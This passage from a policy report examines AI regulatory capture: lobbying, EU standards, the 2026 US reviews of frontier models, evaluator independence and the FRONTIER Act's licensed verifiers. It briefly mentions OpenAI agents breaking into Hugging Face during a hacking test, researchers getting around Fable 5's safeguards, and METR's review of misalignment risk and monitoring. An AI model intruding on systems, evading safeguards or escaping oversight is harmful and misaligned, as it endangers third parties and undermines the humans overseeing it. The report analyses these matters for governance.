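The interviews record informed opinion in a small field. Wei and colleagues did not choose interviewees at random, and they showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, so the experts may have mentioned some they would not have thought of themselves. Agenda-setting received fifteen mentions and advocacy thirteen, but this does not show that agenda-setting is more effective. Experts can see a company's public arguments more easily than its private meetings.

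Some of the experts' reasons are now out of date. One expert said that developers were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not succeeded commercially. OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, although its losses were still growing. In early 2024, the US, UK and EU also had no rules for general-purpose AI in force, and several experts expected companies to recruit more officials once they did. The fear of rules that shut out competitors therefore deserves more weight than it got in 2024. The fear of weak rules is at least as reasonable as before, because companies with more revenue at stake also have more reason to resist regulation.

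### Who brings evidence to regulators

US agencies often ask for public comments before they make a rule or issue guidance. If companies were using these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, we might expect their comments to contain the most evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 AI-related requests for comment from 10 federal agencies.

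The researchers began with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates and anything under two pages, which left 2,664. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited. Its results agreed fairly well with citations the researchers had marked by hand (F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect). They sorted the commenters into six groups and compared how much each group cited in comments of the same length.

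Businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, perhaps because companies leave the legal arguments to them.

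Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. It made up 15.6% of the research they cited, compared with 40.3% for universities. Of the businesses' self-citations, 64% were to preprints, which had not gone through peer review. Across the whole study, 38 commenters from several groups produced more than half of all self-citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. That seems right if capture means overwhelming officials with citations, but a company's main advantage is unpublished knowledge that nobody else can cite. Suppose an agency asks how often monitors should check an AI agent's payments. A university cites ten papers, while a developer cites none and writes that hourly checks are enough, based on its unpublished logs. The developer's claim may matter more to the agency, even though the agency has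 no way to check it.

The study also has no data on whether any comment changed a rule, and many of the 40 requests have not led to a rule. Other research on federal rules in general is mixed. Tran and colleagues describe earlier work that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. Agencies may acknowledge a comment mainly to protect the rule in court.

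### Lobbying, elections and staff moves

In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120%, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry.

Federal lobbying spending by the newer companies has grown since 2023. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to about $3 million over the same years. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025, but the filings give only a total and a list of subjects, so they don't show how much was spent on AI.

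Election spending is larger, and the companies are on different sides. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Critics could describe Anthropic's donation as an investment in barriers to entry and Leading the Future as an investment in weak rules, and the amounts are consistent with both descriptions.

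People have also moved in both directions between industry and government. Sacks joined the government from venture capital, and after leaving his White House post he still chaired the president's council of science advisers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. None of these moves is by itself evidence of favouritism. Unlike the patent examiners, Kelly left no approvals to compare, because the institute tested models under voluntary agreements and did not approve them.

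Records of money and meetings show who had the opportunity to persuade officials and which companies thought it worth paying for, but they can't show that an official would otherwise have decided differently. Companies may spend the most when they expect to lose, in which case the strictest rules would follow the heaviest lobbying. Donors also tend to choose candidates who already agree with them or are likely to win. If 90% of sitting legislators get re-elected, a fund that backs 50 of them can expect about 45 to win even if its money has no effect.

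The same records can also understate influence. When Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support candidates opposed to "misguided regulatory policy", many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI, according to one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees. If a legislator dropped a bill for fear of the firm's money, spending records would not show it, because the firm would not have had to spend the money.

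To show capture, an investigator would need to find a clause's draft from before a company objected, the change the company asked for, the final text and the officials' reasons, and then show that the change harmed the public. The closest example in the interviews concerns Cédric O, a former French minister who later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company. This attempt is unusually well documented, since the person, company and clause are all known. But the final Act still put duties on general-purpose models, so the attempt was at most a partial success.

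### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms. Developers of high-risk systems must provide appropriate accuracy and human oversight, for instance, but much of the detail is left to technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement, so whoever writes the standard decides much of what the law means in practice.

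The Commission gave this job to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organizations, whose joint committee on AI draws its members largely from national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Companies can more easily than charities pay an employee to spend months on a standard. But companies also know how to build the systems, and a count of seats doesn't show who won any argument.

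Delays in the standards have affected the law's timetable. Duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

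Large European companies had publicly asked for a delay, so this outcome suited them. There was also a reasonable case for it, since companies can't easily prepare to meet unfinished standards. It would look much worse if companies had slowed the standards work and then cited the missing standards as a reason to postpone the law. One of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviewees suspected in 2024 that some companies were deliberately delaying standards work, but offered this only as a possibility. Testing that suspicion would require the committee's successive drafts and a record of who objected to what, and standards bodies don't normally publish either.

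## How the United States reviewed frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the US government began reviewing the most capable AI models before their release, under a framework that it called voluntary and kept secret. It also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that people were already using. Developers started waiting for permission, even though Congress had not created an approval regime and the White House denied creating one.

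### The June order

The reviews grew out of Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. President Trump called off signing a first executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed a second version on June 2. Its only major difference from a leaked draft of the first was a review period of 30 days instead of 90, according to a commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

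The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners".
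4. The developer and the government choose the partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30-day window for review ends when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release as news reports often suggest, so the public may wait longer. The tests measure what a model can do, not how well its safety harness restrains it.

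Trump included a clause stating that this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The LessWrong commentary nevertheless described the order as groundwork for a licensing regime.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

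The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to TechCentral, Anthropic said the researchers had simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate before the government acted.

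Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, after a 19-day shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved US organizations. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other developers could not learn from the agreement how to avoid a shutdown.

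OpenAI had a milder experience. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to release the model broadly.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at a progressive think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system, most fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounted to licensing, but argues that the steps together did, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) added that outsiders still did not know which models the framework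 covered or who had access to it. People who usually disagree with progressives about regulation reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order really established an involuntary preapproval regime, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order.

The main objection is legal. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully require a permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. OpenAI could therefore have refused, but it would have risked a shutdown. Counting only lost days of sales, a company that expected a 12-day wait would do better to accept it if it thought refusing had more than a 63% chance of leading to a 19-day shutdown. A sudden shutdown would also cut off customers who had built products on the model, and no rule would have limited it to 19 days,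 so a much smaller chance might have been enough to justify accepting the wait.

The term "de facto licensing" fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5. OpenAI waited for a government decision before a general release, which is how approval regulation works. Commerce stopped Fable 5 after its release because of a reported flaw, which is more like a product recall. Regulators of cars and medicines have recall powers too, but they normally have to publish their reasons.

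### A seven-page secret

The administration finished the framework by August 1 and three days later told a handful of companies that it would not be published. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports concern that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for reviews they knew so little about. Briefing only some companies could favour established developers, even if nobody intended it, because newcomers cannot prepare for a review whose terms only their rivals have heard.

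Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued four agencies. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* said the government would not broadcast things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

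On October 30 the government refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that this came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31.
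- For the legal authority behind it, the government pointed to a seven-page draft of an executive order from May 24.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI labs, from June to September, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The government said it withheld the messages because the lists of trusted partners derive from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. If those customer lists came from the developers, the developers had a large say in who got early access. This may be sensible, because a developer knows which of its customers run power grids or banks. But it would also let a developer reward its best customers with a head start on their competitors, and nobody outside the process can check whether that happened.

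Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test would help hackers and let developers train their models to pass it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* acknowledges this but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. With those details, developers could tell whether a retrained model needed another review, and outsiders could ask whether the government had treated two companies alike.

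### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government already had a body for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps write technical standards, but it cannot approve or block anything. The June order did not mention it, although the agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director.

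About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had already told it to take down an announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. NIST still posted a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute in July, on the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (2026).

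CAISI also kept losing its leaders. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, then dropped Burns within days. The department said it had decided to go in another direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Hindustan Times reports that the White House asked Burns to resign and some officials connected this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were in court over the label.

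As director, Burns would have been testing the work of former colleagues, which could have been a concern. But Burns had worked for two competing labs, so favouring one would have meant disfavouring the other. The best evidence that the revolving door makes officials lenient comes from the US patent office, and it concerns examiners' future employers rather than their past ones. People who have built frontier models are among the few who know how to test them, so a rule against hiring them would leave an agency more dependent on what developers chose to explain.

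Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

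The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If an experienced evaluator costs $400,000 a year including overheads, this budget would pay for 25 evaluators and leave nothing for computing. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it. Without such a law, the administration can rename the centre or move its staff at any time.

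In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Critics told the Associated Press that this could let politics influence the centre's findings, or let officials soften them to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a Commerce official's account that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre, which suggests the move was not simply a White House takeover.

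### Capture, politics or lack of expertise

Three explanations could account for the review system's odd behaviour. AI companies may have captured it, the president's staff may have used it for political ends, or the officials in charge may not have known how to evaluate a model. The main facts fit them unevenly:

| Fact | Industry capture | Political control | Lack of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
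| Review period cut from 90 days to 30 | Fits | Fits | Says little |
| Fable 5 withdrawn | Fits only if a rival arranged it | Fits | Fits |
| GPT-5.6 held back | Fits poorly | Fits, but not as revenge | Fits |
| Burns dropped and CAISI silenced | Fits poorly | Fits | A cause of it, not a result |
| Framework kept secret | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Open models left out | Fits poorly for the leading labs | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |

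The case for capture is strongest for the order itself. The shorter review suited developers. Investors such as David Sacks, who has accused the leading labs of seeking capture, had advised the White House against slow testing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the order as proof that the people who want faster AI development were still in charge, but the LessWrong commentary calls it a significant loss for them. A changed number in a draft does not show who asked for the change, so it cannot establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Trump had also campaigned on the reason he gave.

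Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the events of June. The two companies that suffered were among the largest in the industry, and OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve CAISI's power shortly before they sidelined it. A rival could in theory have used the Commerce Department to remove Fable 5 from the market, but Amazon is an unlikely suspect. Although it builds its own models, it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude.

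Political control fits more of the facts. Anthropic had the worst relationship with the White House and got the harshest treatment, and a former Anthropic employee no longer led the testing centre. But if chance had decided whether Anthropic or OpenAI got the harsher treatment, Anthropic would still have got it half the time. Officials may also have been frightened by a model that could hack. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that it is hard to tell a safety motive from an attempt to crush a disliked company, which seems right on the public evidence.

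If Anthropic was right about the flaw, Commerce treated a common ability as an emergency, perhaps because the officials making decisions did not consult the government's own experts. The government as a whole was not short of expertise, since the NSA knows a great deal about hacking and CAISI had been testing models since the Biden administration. More money for evaluators would not have fixed a failure to consult them.

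The most useful evidence would be a record of what the government tested before June 12. Anthropic's defence was that rival models would also have found flaws in the code. If officials never ran the same request on a rival's model, that would suggest haste or a lack of expertise. If they ran it, got the same result and restricted only Anthropic, political control would be much more likely. Showing capture would require different evidence, such as a message from a competitor asking for the order, followed by a change in officials' plans.

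An ongoing test would have evaluators score each model without knowing who made it, then compare the scores with the government's decisions. Under political control, favoured companies would get their models released sooner than others with the same score. Under capture, the advantage would go to companies that had lobbied or employed former officials, whichever party was in power. If expertise were the problem, two teams scoring the same model would often disagree. With only a few covered models a year, the test would take a long time to reveal anything but gross favouritism. Congressional staff with security clearances could start sooner by reading the 30 withheld records.

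The framework's exclusion of open models is one of two facts that don't fit any of the three explanations well. The leading labs would presumably like the government to slow these competitors, and an administration that wanted control would want control of them too. Officials are also able to test open models, as the Kimi K3 assessment shows. The most likely reason for the exclusion is that the framework is voluntary. Joseph Hoefer, a consultant quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said that a voluntary system was never the right tool for Chinese models, whose makers have little reason to cooperate.

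The government also set up a new review process when it already had a testing centre, CAISI. Some officials complained to Hindustan Times that the order gave CAISI's work to a new group, and they blamed Cairncross for wanting more influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, even though both had wanted security agencies to play a bigger part. Such rivalry can weaken an agency even if no company or voter asked for it.

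### The September accord

By the autumn the White House was relying more on the companies to police themselves. On September 29 six AI companies signed a one-page accord with Trump, who called it morally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says they promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. They also promised outside audits and a committee to oversee the arrangement. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from December 4, the companies committed to hiring the auditors by the end of 2026 and want the committee to meet by January 31, 2027.

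Companies pay their own auditors under this arrangement, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform, and the White House has not explained how it will check the auditors' work. Gujarat at least had a court and a regulator that could close a factory, while a company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment or perhaps another export-control order.

The government may add legal duties for AI companies. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force that has until about February 1, 2027 to report on AI risks. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Clayton said in October that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. Such reports would give regulators a record that didn't depend on auditors the companies had chosen, although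 the companies would still decide what to write in them.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier labs work with the government to establish permanent "embedded evaluators". An outside evaluator normally gets access to a finished model for a limited time. An embedded one would stay at the lab, where it could help prevent dangerous behaviour by models under development and document any that occurred. This matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests, before there was a product to review. OpenAI's agents, for instance, broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills.

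Staying at the lab would also make it easier to check the steps an agent took. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent testing, told the Associated Press that older tests looked only at an agent's final answer.

An evaluator who works inside a lab can face a conflict of interest similar to that of the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA while Boeing managed them. An evaluator who spends years there will make friends and may come to share the lab's view of which risks are serious. The evaluator's independence would depend on who pays, who can end the arrangement and who hears about a problem first. The Associated Press notes that labs can currently limit evaluators' access or stop working with them. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to write a mild report if they expect the lab to end the arrangement over a harsh one.

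Critics have been most suspicious of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The American Conservative objects that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

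That answer addresses the client-pays problem, which has the best experimental evidence behind it, but not the personal ties. Wei and colleagues would count favouritism through such ties as cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that Anthropic had used the ties deliberately, and the criticism includes none. It would help to know how much of METR's budget comes from the foundation, and whether Karnofsky has had any say in the grants since joining Anthropic. But in a field this small, an evaluator with no connection to any lab may also have little experience with frontier models.

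METR's published work is a better guide to its independence than its connections are. In October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that people did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

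An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish the last criticism, because nobody else could have made it. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic still got the conclusion it wanted, and that many people will read only the conclusion. If METR and an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic reviewed the same evidence separately, a consistent gap between their conclusions would be better evidence of bias than anyone's family relationships.

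METR accepted the low-risk conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A weak model can be fairly safe even with poor safeguards, so the review cannot serve as a certification of them. Its conclusion might no longer hold as soon as Anthropic builds a more capable model.

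## Licensed private verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

METR could review Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic allowed it to. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed by outside organizations that hold a government licence. The government would not have to hire thousands of AI experts, but each developer would choose and pay the organization that assesses it.

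### From regulatory markets to private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets*. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of unauthorized payments by AI agents. It licenses several private regulators, which compete for clients and develop their own methods. AI companies must buy oversight from one of them, and the government holds the regulators accountable for the results.

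In 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a related system called "private governance". Developers who chose to join would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a non-profit, turned the idea into model legislation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists insurance coverage and an advantage over competitors as other possible rewards for taking part.

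The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes this arrangement but presents the case for it fairly. Legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the labs do, and rules fixed in advance go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep up. The two-year queue for validating encryption modules is a good reason to try something faster.

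Two states have considered versions of the idea, and the federal bill differs from both:

| | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | State attorney general | Consumer-protection department, up to five | An Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Who must use one | Nobody | Apparently nobody | The largest developers |
| Legal benefit to the developer | A shield from tort liability | Some help in court | None |
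| Outcome by December 2026 | Failed | Enacted in spring 2026 | In a House committee |

Fathom backed SB 813, which would also have let a private body set the standards that developers had to meet. Under the bill, a lax certificate could have done more harm than none, because people injured by a certified model might have lost their right to damages. Connecticut's version is safer in this respect because a certificate helps a company's defence without deciding the case. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Virginia has only ordered a study.

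Connecticut's pilot is apparently part of SB 5, a broad AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, asked the governor to veto SB 5. He signed it. The association complained about fragmented regulation, so its opposition is weak evidence of how developers view the verifiers.

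A voluntary scheme gives verifiers an extra reason to be lenient. If all five verifiers in Connecticut were strict, a developer could do without a certificate. Under a compulsory scheme it would have to hire one of them, so strict verifiers could stay in business as long as no competitor was lenient.

### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925, sorts developers by the computing power they use to train models and by their finances over the previous 36 months:

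| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the government |
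| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer has to meet all three sets. Most start-ups would face none of them, which is evidence against the suspicion that the bill is meant to burden newcomers.

The thresholds can miss even the biggest spenders, though, because a company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. Suppose a lab spent $30 billion of its investors' money on a powerful model, used it only internally and sold nothing. Unless an affiliate had enough revenue, the lab would count as neither large nor very large. It would need no safety framework and no IVO, even though IVOs are supposed to assess the risks of internal use.

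IVOs would assess only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The harness around an ordinary invoice agent would rarely matter on that scale. An IVO would mostly judge a developer's whole safety programme, which requires more discretion than testing a product.

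The bill's standard adds to that discretion. A developer has done enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the model's benefits are worth $20 billion. The risk is acceptable if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. If the IVO accepts the developer's estimate that the benefits are worth $40 billion, that limit rises to 4% without any improvement in the safeguards. An IVO could accept the higher estimate sincerely, just as advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments sincerely overvalued their own clients' companies.

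In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom compares verification to a crash test and contrasts it with an audit of whether a lab kept its promises. The contrast is useful because the compliance auditor would check whether a developer followed its framework, while the IVO would check whether the framework was good enough. But a crash test produces a measurement, and an IVO could measure only some things, such as how often a filter blocks requests for help with a weapon. It would have to estimate the rest.

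### From licence to report

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, with no provision for a Senate vote. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry, and could consult expert panels.

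The bill does not define independence. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write conflict-of-interest rules, which must require IVOs to report where their money comes from and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The definition will need some care because an IVO would earn its fees from the industry it must be independent of.

Once a developer had hired an IVO, the process would go like this:

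1. The developer gives the IVO access to records, staff and systems. It can impose reasonable security rules, and the IVO must describe any important limits on its access.
2. The IVO reports at least every six months, sending the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
3. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will fix any problems. The IVO has another 7 days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
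4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the IVO later learns that an earlier finding no longer holds, it has 7 days to send a supplemental report. The developer must answer to the government within 21 days.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

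Sending reports to both parties at once improves on the FAA's system, in which Boeing employees reported concerns to Boeing's managers. The supplemental reports also address a failure of the credit-rating agencies, which left old ratings in place after adopting stricter models. However, nothing in the bill stops an IVO from showing the developer a draft and softening it before sending the official copy.

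Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license IVOs, but a developer could still deploy a model that its IVO had judged inadequate, as long as the danger was not imminent. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for ignoring its procedures, but it does not clearly require them to carry out an IVO's recommendations. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to push companies to fix gaps early.

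A report's usefulness would also depend on the records behind it. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. The bill would require IVOs and developers to keep the materials supporting each assessment for five years, which is different from recording every change to a harness as it happens. An IVO that arrived after the changes were made might have to rely on the developer's reconstruction of them.

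### Can the developer fire its referee?

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives does not limit a developer's ability to change or dismiss its IVO. A developer that disliked its report could hire a different IVO the next month without giving a reason. The Under Secretary would have the first report, and the second IVO could ask to see it. But an IVO that wanted to keep its client would still have a reason to avoid criticizing it in the first report.

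The bill's payment rules are stricter for compliance auditors than for IVOs, which is odd because IVOs would do the more important and more subjective job. A developer may not make its compliance auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill has no matching ban for IVOs, and it does not bar an IVO from selling consulting services to a developer it assesses. The Under Secretary could fill these gaps through the conflict-of-interest rules, and could also limit dismissals. That power would give companies a strong interest in who became Under Secretary and how that person wrote the rules.

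The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them, so an IVO's financial interests might conflict with high safety standards. It prefers mandatory insurance. Fathom replies that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice, and that competing verifiers would be accountable for real outcomes.

The bill does have serious grounds for revoking a licence. The Under Secretary's rules would require revocation if an IVO's plan was misleading, or if the IVO departed from the plan in an important way, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

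This last ground resembles Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentives, since an IVO would lose money if it missed a problem but not if it reported one. A cautious IVO might also recommend every fix it could think of, which would make the important ones harder to notice.

Suppose an IVO makes $10 million a year from each of three clients, and a damning report carries a 30% chance of losing one of them. The expected cost of issuing that report is $3 million a year. A lenient report could cost the IVO its licence and the whole $30 million, so leniency is more profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below 10%. The chance would be unlikely to reach 10% if the Under Secretary rarely examined IVOs' work.

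The earlier evidence favors the Institute's position on this bill as introduced. The threat of losing their certificates did not keep auditors in Gujarat honest before the reforms there. The record of the rating agencies suggests that competition does not help much either when companies choose who assesses them.

Revoking a licence would also be difficult if there were few IVOs. With two IVOs and six very large developers, revoking one licence could leave three developers without a verifier, and an Under Secretary would hesitate to do that. The EU extended its deadlines for medical devices partly because it had too few certifiers. Licensing more IVOs would make revocation easier, but it would also make it easier for developers to shop for a lenient verifier.

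But one provision in the bill could make Fathom's reply much stronger. It lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If these assessments were ordered at random and given to a different IVO, they would be close to the re-checks in Gujarat. Six developers with two reports a year would produce only 12 reports, so re-checking a fifth would mean two or three extra assessments. The bill does not require any re-checks or specify who would pay for them, and the fees it collects from developers cover only the cost of registering those developers.

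Every year the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would study the number of IVOs, their capacity, the barriers to new ones and their independence from the AI industry. The GAO works for Congress, so a captured Commerce Department could not easily suppress its findings. But the GAO would be studying the market for verifiers, so it could find that every IVO had enough staff and money without learning whether their reports were accurate.

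### Immunity and secrecy

Fear of lawsuits would do little to keep IVOs honest, because the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, a term the bill defines using the law that protects makers of vaccines and other pandemic treatments. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the Commerce Department's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

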